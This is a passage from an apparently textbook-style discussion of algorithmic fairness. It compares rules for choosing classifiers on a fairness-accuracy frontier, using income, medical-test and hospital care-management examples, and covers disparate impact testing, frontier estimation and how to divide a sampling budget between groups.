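I find the priority view the most convincing of these for cancer screening, where better predictions for one patient needn't mean worse predictions for another. It explains why the worse-served group deserves extra weight without treating a missed cancer in the other group as progress. Its weakness is that it doesn't supply a value for $k$, on which the choice between Q and R depends.

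These theories are about how people's lives go, and a classifier's error rate is only a small part of that. In the Adult data, prioritizing the group with the higher risk would have meant prioritizing men, who also had higher incomes. Before applying Rawls or Parfit to a risk vector, a designer has to explain why the group with the higher risk is also worse off, or else weight the groups by something other than their errors.

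On CelebA, a utilitarian, a Rawlsian and an egalitarian who all judged by accuracy would choose between two almost identical classifiers. Among the networks trained on one attribute at a time, excluding FairMixup and its own baseline, plain g-SMOTE had the highest overall accuracy. Adaptive g-SMOTE had the highest accuracy for the worse-served group and the smallest accuracy gap, at 4.1 points. The three would disagree sharply only if the egalitarian compared recall instead. The egalitarian would then choose the penalised network, which had the smallest recall gap, at 3.8 points. However, for every 1,000 people with an attribute in each group, that network misses 178 more in one group and 90 more in the other than an ordinarily trained network does.

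## Incomes in North Dakota: choosing a point when groups are not equally predictable

The moral theories applied to the six classifiers all used a group's full risk, including errors that no classifier could avoid. A designer can instead compare each group's risk with the lowest risk achievable for that group, or with the group's risk under a simple default prediction. The Pareto front only rules out dominated classifiers, so it doesn't determine which comparison to use. When one group's outcomes are much easier to predict than another's, the comparisons can lead to very different points on the front.

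### Four rules

Let $r_g^*$ be the lowest achievable risk for group $g$, and let $h_0$ be a baseline, usually a prediction that ignores the inputs, such as the average income. The difference $r_g(h_0) - r_g^*$ is the group's possible gain, the most that any classifier could lower its risk from the baseline. Four rules for choosing a classifier use these quantities:

| Rule | Formula | Groups count as equally well served if they have |
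|---|---|---|
| Worst risk | $\min_h \max_g\, r_g(h)$ | the same risk |
| Excess risk | $\min_h \max_g\, [r_g(h) - r_g^*]$ | the same excess over their own lowest risk |
| Gain | $\max_h \min_g\, [r_g(h_0) - r_g(h)]$ | the same reduction in risk from the baseline |
| Relative improvement | $\max_h \min_g\, \dfrac{r_g(h_0) - r_g(h)}{r_g(h_0) - r_g^*}$ | the same share of their possible gain |

The worst-risk rule is the minimax rule of the earlier sections. Statisticians have known the excess-risk rule as minimax regret since the 1950s. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (Hastings, Jung and colleagues, 2024) credits Alekh Agarwal and Tong Zhang with proposing it in 2022 as a way to train models when some groups' outcomes are noisier than others'. The gain rule comes from Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann's 2015 work on linear regression, and Han and colleagues proposed the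 relative rule.

The relative rule is closer to the excess-risk rule than it looks, because

$$\frac{r_g(h_0) - r_g(h)}{r_g(h_0) - r_g^*} = 1 - \frac{r_g(h) - r_g^*}{r_g(h_0) - r_g^*}.$$

It therefore minimises the worst excess risk after dividing each group's excess by its possible gain. If all groups have the same possible gain, it agrees with the excess-risk rule. The worst-risk rule agrees with the excess-risk rule if all groups have the same lowest risk, and with the gain rule if the baseline gives all groups the same risk. When the front is a single point, as with the original test score, every rule can choose that point, so the choice of rule matters mainly when the groups' interests conflict.

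### Predicting income from age

Han and colleagues compared the rules on 2018 records of full-time workers from the American Community Survey. In North Dakota, they predicted the logarithm of income from age alone, using the same straight line for white and non-white workers and the average as the baseline. Age predicted income much better for non-white workers, whose possible gain over the baseline was about ten times that of white workers.

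The excess-risk rule gave non-white workers 82% of their possible gain and white workers −74%. The negative figure means that predictions for white workers were worse than if the model had ignored age and predicted the average for everyone. The relative rule gave both groups 57%.

The result is lopsided because non-white workers' possible gain is about ten times white workers'. If white workers' possible gain is 1 unit, the excess-risk rule leaves both groups about 1.8 units above their lowest risk. That is about 18% of the possible gain for non-white workers, but about 180% for white workers.

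Han and colleagues present this as a failure of the excess-risk rule, but switching to the relative rule improves predictions for white workers by about 1.3 units and worsens them for non-white workers by about 2.5. If an error of a given size does the same harm to anyone, the switch hurts non-white workers more than it helps white workers. The relative rule is attractive only to someone who cares about the share of the possible gain that each group gets, and not just about the size of its errors.

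The excess-risk rule always gives the group with more to gain a larger share of its possible gain. In Hawaii, age predicted income much better for white workers than for non-white workers, and the rule gave white workers 78% of their possible gain and non-white workers 24%. In North Dakota, when education was the only input, women had about three times as much to gain as men, and the rule gave women 58% of their possible gain and men −28%.

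Differences like these were common. Han and colleagues predicted income from each of four inputs separately in 50 states, grouping workers either by sex or by race. The two groups' possible gains were within about 25% of each other in only 27% of these 400 cases, and one group's was more than twice the other's in 26%. The results were most unequal when the input was whether a person was the head of the household. With that input, the possible gains for white and non-white workers differed by more than a factor of two in 43 of the 50 states.

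A real lender or employer would use more than one input, which can make the groups more alike. With all four inputs, one group's possible gain in California was only 14% to 22% larger than the other's. In North Dakota, non-white workers still had about three times as much to gain as white workers. Chance may have exaggerated the tenfold difference, because North Dakota has few non-white workers and its result for age was among the most extreme of the 50 states.

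### The four rules on the Brier example

In the earlier example with no inputs, an outcome has a probability of 0.1 in group r and 0.4 in group b, and everyone must get the same prediction $h$. A baseline prediction of 0.5 gives both groups a Brier score of 0.50. The lowest achievable scores are 0.18 for group r and 0.48 for group b, so group r could improve by 0.32 and group b by only 0.02.

| Rule | Prediction | Risk, group r | Risk, group b | Share of possible gain, r | Share of possible gain, b |
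|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst risk | 0.40 | 0.360 | 0.480 | 44% | 100% |
| Gain | 0.40 | 0.360 | 0.480 | 44% | 100% |
| Excess risk | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.525 | 86% | −125% |
| Relative improvement | 0.34 | 0.295 | 0.487 | 64% | 64% |

The worst-risk rule serves the noisier group completely, because group b has the higher risk at every point on the front.

Under the excess-risk rule, the prediction is halfway between the groups' probabilities, where $2(h - 0.1)^2 = 2(0.4 - h)^2$. If the groups are the same size, this is also the prediction with the lowest average risk. But it leaves group b with a score of 0.525, which is worse than the baseline.

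The relative rule divides these excess risks by 0.32 and 0.02. That makes a given distance from the best prediction count four times as much for group b as for group r, so the chosen prediction is four times as far from 0.1 as from 0.4. Both groups do better than the baseline. Han and colleagues prove that no group does worse than the baseline under this rule, provided the baseline is one of the available classifiers. The baseline gives every group a relative improvement of zero, so the largest achievable minimum improvement can't be negative. The gain rule has the same guarantee for the same reason.

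### Relative improvement as a bargain

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a solution to a game theory problem in which two parties must agree on one of many possible outcomes. If they can't agree, both get a fallback called the disagreement point. The ideal point combines the best outcome for one party with the best outcome for the other, and is usually not feasible. Their solution is the last feasible point on the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point. It gives each party the same share of the most it could have gained.

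Han and colleagues treat the groups as the parties, the baseline as the disagreement point and the Utopia point as the ideal. With two groups, the relative rule is then exactly the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- **Pareto optimality.** Nothing feasible dominates the chosen point.
- **Symmetry.** Swapping the groups' names only swaps their results.
- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying one group's losses by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change which classifier the rule chooses.
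- **Individual monotonicity.** If more classifiers become available, a group's risk does not rise, as long as the baseline and the other group's lowest achievable risk stay the same.

The other rules also correspond to known bargaining solutions, the gain rule to the egalitarian solution and the excess-risk rule to the equal-loss solution. Neither solution is scale-invariant. John Nash's better-known solution, which maximises the product of the groups' gains, is scale-invariant but violates individual monotonicity. In the Brier example, it would give a prediction of about 0.37.

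No rule satisfies all four axioms for three or more groups. Han and colleagues then use a lexicographic version of the relative rule, which satisfies a weaker form of individual monotonicity.

They summarise individual monotonicity by saying that more options help every group, but the axiom guarantees less than that. Suppose the baseline makes 50 errors per hundred in each group, and the only other classifier makes 40 in each. The relative rule chooses the second classifier, and both groups get all of their possible gain. Now suppose a third classifier becomes available, with 50 errors for group r and 30 for group b, and the designer may use lotteries. Group b's possible gain has doubled, so the rule uses the third classifier for a random third of people and the second for the rest. Group b's errors fall to 36.7, but group r's rise to 43.3, even though the second classifier is still available.

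The axiom does not protect group r here because group b's lowest achievable risk has changed. The excess-risk rule would hurt group r even more, giving it 45 errors and group b 35. The worst-risk and gain rules would keep the original classifier. Someone who thinks a discovery about one group should never make another group worse off therefore has a reason to prefer the gain rule, which Han and colleagues recommend to people who put this kind of monotonicity first. They offer the axioms as a guide to choosing a rule and do not say the relative rule is always best.

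Scale invariance is also less obviously desirable for classifiers than for bargaining. Bargaining theorists often assume that they can't compare one person's satisfaction with another's, so a solution shouldn't depend on the units they measure it in. But group risks already share a unit. Ten wrongly rejected loan applications per hundred means the same in both groups, and a scale-invariant rule doesn't use this information. The axiom is easier to defend when the losses aren't comparable, for example when one hospital scores patients' pain out of 10 and another out of 100.

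### Differences and ratios

A gap of one percentage point between two groups' risks means that one group has twice the error rate of the other if the risks are 1% and 2%, but nearly the same rate if they are 40% and 41%. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) therefore measures disparity by the ratio of the two risks. The ratio also stays the same when both groups' losses are multiplied by the same number, and it fits legal standards that compare groups by ratios.

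A ratio can exaggerate when both risks are tiny. If a classifier makes 1 error per 100,000 people in one group and 10 in the other, the ratio is 10, although few people would worry about the difference. Than therefore uses

$$\frac{r_1(h)}{\max\{r_2(h),\, c\}},$$

where $c$ is the level below which differences in risk no longer matter much. With $c$ at 1%, the ratio in this example falls from 10 to 0.01.

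The ratio also depends on whether one counts errors or successes. Error rates of 1% and 2% have a ratio of 2, while the matching accuracies of 99% and 98% have a ratio of about 1.01. Unlike relative improvement, a risk ratio includes noise, so in the Brier example it would be 2.7 even if each group had its own best prediction.

Relative improvement divides by the possible gain, so it is very sensitive to small changes when that gain is small. Group b's possible gain in the Brier example is only 0.02, so a change of 0.01 in its risk counts as half of everything it could gain. Estimates are also less reliable when the possible gain is small. The error bound that Han and colleagues prove for limited data grows in inverse proportion to the smallest of the groups' possible gains.

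### Noise and the worst-risk rule

The strongest argument for subtracting each group's lowest risk is that the worst-risk rule can change its choice when nothing has changed except the noise. In the earlier example of a university that predicts grades, suppose that group b's average grade is 3 points above group r's at every test score. The variance of grades around the average is 4 in group r. The university adds some number of points to group r's average, and uses the result for everyone:

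| Variance of grades, group b | Points added, worst-risk rule | Points added, excess-risk rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 2.33 | 1.5 |
| 13 or more | 3 | 1.5 |

As group b's grades become more random, the worst-risk rule moves from an even compromise to predictions that suit only group b. Group b's students get better predictions and group r's students get worse ones, but the extra randomness is as hard to predict as before. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* that when one group is much noisier than the others, worst-risk training may optimise for that group alone.

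Hastings and colleagues show that, with squared error, the excess-risk rule minimises the largest average squared distance between the predictions and the true averages for any group, provided the model can represent each group's true averages. The rule requires more computation, because Agarwal and Zhang's method first has to train a separate model for each group to find that group's lowest risk. Hastings and colleagues developed a method that avoids this step, and on the CelebA photographs it was faster and performed about as well.

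The worst-risk rule is also impossible to apply in some problems. Zhang, Huang and Imai (2026), in *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data*, use experiments from several places to predict how much a treatment will help each person. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment, so the noise in individual effects, and therefore the total risk, generally can't be known. Researchers can still estimate the excess risk, because the noise cancels out of it.

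Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations with ten sites. The excess-risk rule had a smaller worst-case error than both the gain rule with a baseline of no effect and a single model trained on all the data. However, they measured error as the distance from each site's true effects, which is the quantity the excess-risk rule minimises. They did not simulate the worst-risk rule.

The argument from noise shows that a high risk is a poor sign that better training could help, but it doesn't refute the worst-risk rule as a moral view. Someone who believes that the group with the most errors deserves priority may want to favour that group whatever the source of its errors, up to some limit.

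### Patients with different medical tests

Hospitals give patients different combinations of tests, and this alone can make some groups harder to predict. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) define a group as the patients who had the same tests. They prove that, for patients from the same population, extra tests can't raise the lowest achievable loss, just as a new variable can't raise the noise.

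Their neural network has a separate first stage for each group, which converts whatever tests the patients had into a common format, and a final stage that all groups share. During training, they give more weight to groups with a high excess loss. To estimate a group's lowest achievable loss, they train models on part of its records and test them on the rest. They then subtract a margin for uncertainty, because an estimate that is too high would make the group's excess loss look smaller than it is.

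Such a network processes each group separately, so in principle its front is a single point. With limited data and training time, though, the rule still affects which groups the network learns to predict well.

Konti and colleagues show this in a simulation with four groups of patients from one population. The largest group had only very noisy tests, and its lowest achievable cross-entropy was 1.01, barely better than the 1.10 from giving every diagnosis the same probability. The smallest group had all four tests and could have reached 0.15. Worst-risk training concentrated on the largest group, whose loss could hardly fall any further. That group ended within 0.02 of its lowest achievable loss, while the smallest group ended 0.51 above its own. Excess-risk training reduced the worst excess loss to 0.39. In a second simulation, where the groups had no tests in common, it reduced the worst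 excess loss from 0.27 to 0.12.

The advantage disappeared when the smallest group had only 30 patients and the largest had 20,000. The smallest group then also had the highest total loss, so both rules gave it priority.

Results on real data were much less clear. The table gives the worst excess loss for the same network trained in two ways:

| Data | Worst-risk training | Excess-risk training |
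|---|---|---|
| Health survey, 17,005 adults | 0.275 | 0.264 |
| Heart patients at four hospitals, 920 people | 0.197 | 0.276 |
| Breast examinations, 128,680 records | 0.177 | 0.165 |

Konti and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons. The health survey groups had similar lowest losses, so the two rules differed little. Among the heart patients, excess-risk training did worse even on excess risk. One hospital, in Switzerland, had only 123 patients. Its estimated lowest loss was 0.238, but the margin for uncertainty reduced this to 0.076, making the hospital look much further from its best than it probably was. The scores in the table use the same estimates, so they are also unreliable for small hospitals.

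According to the abstract, the full method reduced the worst group's loss by up to 79% compared with existing methods. That figure comes from the breast examinations, in a version where no two groups shared an image type. The excess-risk rule doesn't explain it, because the researchers' own network did slightly better there with ordinary worst-risk training (1.004) than with the full method (1.051). The simulations support the theory about noise, but the real data don't yet show that hospitals would gain much by switching from worst risk to excess risk.

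### The baseline can decide the result

The gain and relative rules both need a baseline, and in the Brier example a different baseline can reverse their choices:

| Baseline prediction | Gain rule | Relative rule | Share of possible gain for each group under the relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 64% |

The relative rule favours group b when the baseline is 0.5 and group r, just as strongly, when the baseline is 0. Both groups get 64% of their possible gain in either case, so the percentages look equally fair, but group b's risk rises from 0.487 with the first baseline to 0.595 with the second.

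A baseline of 0.25 is already on the front, so neither group can gain without the other losing, and both rules keep the baseline. The same is true of any baseline between 0.1 and 0.4. Whoever chooses the baseline can therefore get any point on the front and call it the fair one.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this for the gain rule with squared error. The rule returns the baseline if the baseline is itself a weighted average of the groups' best predictions, and otherwise returns the closest such average. Mo and colleagues make the same objection, that the result is drawn towards the baseline and is only as good as the baseline. The excess-risk rule avoids this problem by comparing each group with its own best classifier.

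Han and colleagues accept that the relative rule depends on the baseline, but reply that an improvement only means something relative to a starting point and that a different baseline defines a different bargaining problem. The baseline should be easy to interpret, fixed in advance and free of any earlier compromise between the groups. For classification, they suggest using the more common outcome or the overall rate of the outcome. In the Brier example with groups of equal size, the more common outcome is 0, which favours group r as a baseline, and the overall rate is 0.25, which rules out any change.

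The second problem is less likely when the inputs are useful, because a classifier that uses them can usually do better than the overall rate for both groups. The first problem remains, because a baseline of 0 gives group b a risk of 0.80 and group r a risk of 0.20, and the bargain carries part of group b's disadvantage into the result. This matters most when the baseline is a model already in use, which Han and colleagues also allow. If the old model served one group badly, a partial repair will count as a fair share of the gains under the relative rule. People subject to a classifier also usually cannot walk away and insist on the baseline, as parties to a real negotiation can.

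### When a group's own best is poor

Comparing each group with its own best classifier can make a group look well served even when its data are poor. In the simulation by Konti and colleagues, patients in the largest group came from the same population as everyone else but had only the noisiest tests. The group's excess loss was 0.02, so it appeared to be served almost perfectly, and it also got about three quarters of its possible gain over a uniform guess. Yet its predictions were close to useless, and the same patients could have had very good ones with better tests.

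These measures can also get worse when a hospital improves its data. Suppose the baseline makes 50 errors per hundred patients, the lowest achievable number is 30, and the model makes 32. The hospital then adds a test that lowers the achievable minimum to 20, but the model only partly learns to use it and makes 27 errors. Although patients get better predictions, their excess risk rises from 2 to 7 errors per hundred, and their relative improvement falls from 90% to 77%.

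One could instead compare every group from the same population with the best-measured group. The largest group in the simulation would then be about 0.88 above the standard instead of 0.02, which correctly shows that it has the worst problem. But this standard is a bad target for training, because no classifier could close the gap using the tests those patients had, and training would again concentrate on a group whose results it couldn't improve.

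It makes more sense to use excess risk when deciding how to train a model, and total risk when deciding where to collect better data. If a hospital published only excess risk or relative improvement, readers could not see which patients most need better tests.

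## A hospital care-management algorithm: estimating the front from limited data

All the rules for choosing a point on the front assume that the group risks are known. In practice, a designer has to estimate them from records, which may describe the wrong outcome or cover too few people. A commercial algorithm used in American healthcare relied on records of the wrong outcome, and researchers who looked for a better algorithm had to work with records that covered too few people.

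The algorithm chose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are limited because the programmes are expensive. Ziad Obermeyer and three co-authors studied the algorithm at a large academic hospital, where it gave each patient a risk score. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the hospital automatically enrolled patients above the 97th percentile, and those above the 55th received a referral.

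The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, and the hospital treated that cost as a measure of need. But Black patients had lower costs than equally sick White patients, partly because they had less access to care, so Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and his co-authors calculated in a 2019 *Science* paper that correcting this would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

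### Predicting the wrong outcome

A front is only as good as the labels behind it. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients in each of two groups need extra care. In group A, all 30 will have high medical costs. In group B, only 20 will, because the other 10 can't get appointments. Nobody else in either group will have high costs. The table gives wrong decisions per 100 patients:

| Patients flagged | Risk by cost, A and B | Risk by need, A and B |
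|---|---|---|
| Everyone who will have high costs | 0 and 0 | 0 and 10 |
| Everyone who needs care | 0 and 10 | 0 and 0 |

When judged by the cost labels, the first classifier makes no errors in either group, so it is on the front and on the equal-risk line, satisfies equalized odds, and gives neither group any excess risk. But it misses a third of the group B patients who need care. The second classifier finds all of them, but a designer who had only the cost labels would discard it as dominated. More records of the same kind or a stricter fairness constraint would not reveal the mistake.

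Researchers re-examining the hospital's algorithm have used a better label, the number of active chronic illnesses a patient has in the following year. This label can still miss undiagnosed illnesses in patients who rarely see a doctor. Hospitals also assume that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, but some may be too ill for it to help much. To measure benefit directly, a hospital would have to estimate how each patient would do with and without the programme.

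### Less discriminatory alternatives

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is deliberate discrimination, from disparate impact, where a policy harms one protected group more than another regardless of intent. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual three steps in a disparate impact case. The first is to establish that the policy affects a protected group disproportionately. The second is to decide whether the policy is necessary for a legitimate interest, such as identifying the patients with the greatest needs. If it is, the third step is to determine whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same interest, in which case the policy is unlawful.

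Courts disagree about whether the alternative must reduce the disparity by a meaningful amount. Auerbach and colleagues cite a 2017 count in which six federal appeals courts considered the size of the disparity in employment cases and three opposed doing so.

The legal force of the disparate impact test depends on the statute. Title VII, which covers employment, has included the test in its text since 1991, and workers can sue under it. Title VI covers organisations that receive federal money, including many hospitals, but its disparate impact rules come from agency regulations, and enforcement is up to the agencies. An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact liability from its own Title VI regulations. These changes make a federal case against a hospital over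 an algorithm like this one much less likely, though a hospital can still choose to look for a better algorithm.

Liu and Molinari connect the third step to the fairness-accuracy frontier. They treat group risks that are not on the frontier as evidence that the algorithm has a less discriminatory alternative.

The match is imperfect, because the law asks whether an alternative serves the organisation's interest, which may not require protecting each group's accuracy separately. In the table of six classifiers, P is on the frontier, but Q has a lower overall risk and a smaller gap. Q is therefore a less discriminatory alternative to P for a lender whose legitimate interest is overall accuracy. (The reverse can also happen. An algorithm may be off the frontier only because another is more accurate with the same gap, and that other algorithm is better but not less discriminatory.)

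### Testing for an improvement

Auerbach and colleagues designed a test of whether some algorithm is more accurate for both groups and has a smaller gap than the one in use. It works as follows:

1. Divide the records at random into two halves.
2. Use the first half to train a candidate algorithm, by any method.
3. Use the second half to test whether the candidate is more accurate for the first group, more accurate for the second, and has a smaller gap. Keep the largest of the three p-values, so that the evidence must be strong on all three counts.
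4. Repeat with new random divisions and take the median p-value. For a 5% significance level, conclude that an improvement exists only if the median is below 0.025.

Repeating the random division makes cheating harder. Someone who wants to prove discrimination could otherwise try many divisions and report only the most favourable. If each division gave an independent result, ten attempts at a 5% test would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. With seven divisions and the median rule, a false positive requires at least four p-values below 0.025, which would happen by chance about once in 78,000 attempts. These figures are only illustrative, because real divisions of the same records are not independent. Auerbach and colleagues prove that with enough divisions the median rule is more robust to such manipulation than a single division.

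They applied the test to records of 43,202 White patients and 5,582 Black patients. The candidate algorithms predicted illness instead of cost, enrolled the top 3% like the hospital's algorithm, and did not use race. Accuracy for each group was the average number of chronic illnesses among its enrolled patients, and the gap was the difference between these averages. The figures below are averages over seven divisions, with a random forest as the candidate:

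| | Hospital's algorithm | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses per enrolled Black patient | 6.54 | 7.60 |
| Illnesses per enrolled White patient | 5.13 | 7.35 |
| Gap | 1.41 | 0.25 |

The median p-value was 0.0001, which is strong evidence that the hospital could have done better on all three measures. Linear regression gave similar results, so the improvement probably came from predicting illness instead of cost, not from a more sophisticated model.

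The average gap fell by 82%, but at the 5% level Auerbach and colleagues could establish only a reduction of up to 64% with no loss of accuracy for either group. They could also establish an accuracy gain of up to 9% for both groups without widening the gap, although the average gains in the table were 16% for Black patients and 43% for White patients. The small number of enrolled Black patients probably explains much of the difference between the averages and what the test could establish. If they made up 17.7% of enrolled patients, as in the 2019 study, each test half contained only about 130 of them.

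The hospital's algorithm counts as more accurate for Black patients than for White patients under this definition, because Black patients had to be sicker to be enrolled. An algorithm that enrolled only a few of the very sickest Black patients would score even higher. The measure doesn't include the number of patients enrolled from each group, so a hospital should report that too.

The result also depends on how the hospital defines its interest. When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by the medical costs of enrolled patients but kept the same measure of fairness, they found no significant evidence of an improvement. A hospital would have a much stronger defence if it could persuade a court that its legitimate interest was finding expensive patients rather than sick ones.

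Failing to find an improvement does not prove that none exists. The sample may be too small, or the method for training candidates may have missed a better algorithm. Auerbach and colleagues prove that the test will eventually detect an improvement if one exists, but their proof covers only training methods that are certain to find one with enough data.

### Estimating the whole frontier

Liu and Molinari estimate the whole frontier instead of comparing an algorithm with one candidate at a time. The feasible set is convex, so it is completely described by its support function, which gives how far the set extends in each direction. Finding how far it extends towards the lower left means minimizing a weighted sum of the two group risks, as in the reweighting methods used for the intensive care data.

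Finding this minimum does not require training a new classifier for every set of weights. Let $\theta_d^g(x)$ be the contribution to group $g$'s risk from making decision $d$ for people with inputs $x$. For weights $w_r$ and $w_b$, the lowest weighted risk is

$$E\Big[\min_{d \in \{0,1\}}\big(w_r\,\theta_d^r(X) + w_b\,\theta_d^b(X)\big)\Big].$$

In the original test-score example, with equal weights and groups of equal size, admitting someone who passes contributes 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 7/24 and rejecting them contributes 17/24, so admitting is better. For someone who fails, the figures are reversed and rejecting is better. The lowest weighted risk is therefore 7/24.

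Each set of weights gives a straight line that the feasible set touches but does not cross, and all the lines together outline the set. With real data, the researcher first estimates $\theta$ for each set of inputs, then chooses the better decision for each person and averages the results over the sample.

This also provides a way to test whether an existing algorithm is on the Pareto front. If it is, its weighted risk equals the minimum for at least one set of weights. If its risk is above the minimum for every set, some other algorithm is better for both groups. A university that ignores the test score has a weighted risk of 1/2 whatever the weights, while the minimum is never more than 1/3, so its risk is always at least 1/6 too high. The researcher also has to consider negative weights for one group to cover the parts of the fairness-accuracy frontier that extend beyond the Pareto front.

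The statistics are difficult when admitting and rejecting someone are almost equally good, because a small error in $\theta$ can then reverse the decision. In their February 2024 draft, Liu and Molinari assume that few people are close to such a tie. For inputs that take only a few values, such as pass or fail, they suggest adding a little random noise so that the assumption holds. They then prove that the errors in the estimated support function are approximately normal in large samples. This lets them test hypotheses about the frontier and estimate how far an algorithm is from the fairest point on it.

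In the 2025 version, Liu and Molinari used debiased machine learning, a technique that limits how much errors in a first-stage prediction affect the final estimate. They applied it to hospital care management and found algorithms on the frontier that were both fairer and more accurate than existing ones, which agrees with the result of Auerbach and colleagues. An estimated frontier provides more information than a single comparison. But a hospital with limited places needs a comparison that respects this limit, and Auerbach and colleagues point out that the 2024 method considers all possible algorithms and cannot handle a limit such as enrolling only 3% of patients.

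Some records have no label. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so a frontier estimated from past borrowers may be wrong for applicants as a whole. Liu and colleagues extended the statistical methods to such cases in June 2026.

### Estimating the limit from soft labels

Sharma and colleagues estimate a different frontier, overall error against disparity in decisions, using only each person's group and soft label. Without a fairness constraint, the best classifier predicts "yes" when the probability is above one half. To give two groups similar rates of positive decisions with the fewest extra errors, the best method is to raise this threshold for the group with more positive decisions and lower it for the other. For a group that makes up a share $\pi$ of the population, the threshold becomes

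$$\frac{1}{2} \pm \frac{\lambda}{2\pi},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. A different formula applies to equal true positive rates.

Suppose four people in one group have probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.2, and four in the other have 0.8, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, three people in the first group and one in the second get a positive decision, and the expected error rate is 26.25% in each group. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 changes the thresholds to 0.6 and 0.4. Two people in each group now get a positive decision, and the expected error rate rises to 28.75%. The increase is small because the decision changes only for the two people whose probabilities are closest to 0.5, at 0.55 and 0.45.

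The algorithm searches for the value of $\lambda$ that achieves a chosen level of disparity by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. It uses one part of the data to set the thresholds and another to estimate the error and disparity. Sharma and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the number of exact soft labels grows.

The thresholds differ between groups, so the limit applies to classifiers that can use group membership. A lender that must apply the same rule to everyone may be unable to reach it. Problems with the labels also affect the estimate. If a hospital's soft labels were probabilities of high medical costs, the estimated limit would apply to predicting cost, however precise the probabilities were.

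### How estimation shifts errors between groups

A designer with a limited sample also misses the intended point on the frontier. In the earlier example with no inputs, where the outcome has a probability of 0.1 in group r and 0.4 in group b, the best single prediction under equal weights is 0.25. Suppose the designer estimates 0.26 instead. Group r's Brier score rises from 0.2250 to 0.2312, and group b's falls from 0.5250 to 0.5192. The average of the two rises by only 0.0002, but each group's score changes by about 30 times as much.

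If the estimate is off by $\varepsilon$, the change in the risk of a group with probability $p$ is

$$2\varepsilon^2 + 4\varepsilon\,(0.25 - p).$$

The first term is the same for both groups and always positive. The second is positive for one group and negative for the other, and cancels out in the average. For small errors, the second term is much larger in magnitude than the first. Predicting 0.26 amounts to putting 47% of the weight on group r and 53% on group b, so the designer has unintentionally favoured group b.

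Fallah and colleagues prove a similar result for linear prediction with many inputs. As the number of samples $n$ grows, the overall loss from estimation shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, but the shift in risk between groups shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 times as many records, the overall loss falls to about a hundredth, but the typical shift between groups falls only to a tenth. A model can therefore appear very close to the designer's target while still favouring one group more than intended.

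In the special case where the inputs vary equally in all directions and the designer knows by how much, each group has a nearly 50% chance of benefiting from the estimation error when samples are large. The same error can't benefit both groups, because the weighted risk was already at its minimum. So almost every large sample makes one group slightly better off than intended and the other slightly worse off.

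Part of the effect of estimation error is systematic. In simulations with 15 inputs and 30 records per group, Fallah and colleagues found that estimation raised average risk more for the group whose inputs varied more, so equal samples do not guarantee that estimation error harms both groups equally. When the inputs varied equally but one group had 50 records and the other 30, average risk rose by about the same amount for both. In other simulations, the model's trade-off tended to be less extreme than the one the designer had chosen. When the designer gave one group a low weight, the resulting model suited a somewhat higher weight, and the reverse happened with high weights.

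### Dividing a sampling budget

Suppose a lender can collect only 1,000 repayment records. How many should come from each group depends on what the lender already knows about the applicants. Fallah and colleagues first consider a lender who has few repayment records but has application data for everyone, and so knows how the inputs vary in each group. The best method in this case is to fit a separate linear model for each group, then use the known variation in the inputs to combine the two into a single predictor.

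In the simplest case, where each group's inputs vary equally in all directions, the part of the overall loss that depends on the sample sizes is proportional to

$$\frac{(\lambda\,\sigma_r\,\rho_r)^2}{n_r} + \frac{\big((1-\lambda)\,\sigma_b\,\rho_b\big)^2}{n_b}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is now the weight on group r's risk, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in a group's outcomes, and $\rho$ measures how much its inputs vary. For a fixed total, this is smallest when

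$$\frac{n_r}{n_b} = \frac{\lambda\,\sigma_r\,\rho_r}{(1-\lambda)\,\sigma_b\,\rho_b}.$$

A group should get more of the sample if its errors matter more to the designer, its outcomes are noisier or its inputs vary more. Each noisy record carries less information, so the designer needs more of them. The rule resembles one that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 for dividing a survey sample among parts of a population.

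Suppose the weights are equal, the inputs vary equally, and the noise has a variance of 4 in group r and 9 in group b. The rule then gives 400 records to group r and 600 to group b. Taking 500 from each would make the loss only 4% larger, so the exact division matters little here. With a weight of 0.75 on group r, the rule gives it about 667 records, and an equal division would be about 11% worse. (The rule assumes that records cost the same in both groups.)

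The best shared predictor also depends on how common each input is in each group. When these frequencies are unknown, estimating them adds a second source of error. In the earlier example, 30% of group r and 10% of group b had a certain medical history. Among people with that history, the chance of illness was 0.2 in group r and 0.6 in group b, so the best shared prediction was 0.3. If a small sample suggested that 15% of group b had this history, the prediction would rise to 0.33. This mistake would not have changed the prediction if the chance of illness had been the same in both groups.

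For linear models, Fallah and colleagues show that this second error grows with the squared difference between the groups' best predictors and shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{n_r} + \frac{1}{n_b},$$

which is smallest when the samples are equal. When the groups are similar, the designer should therefore follow the first rule. The more their best predictors differ, the closer the division should be to half and half, even if the designer gives one group much more weight. Simulations showed the same shift. This conclusion is about the designer's overall loss, and Fallah and colleagues advise checking each group's risk as well.

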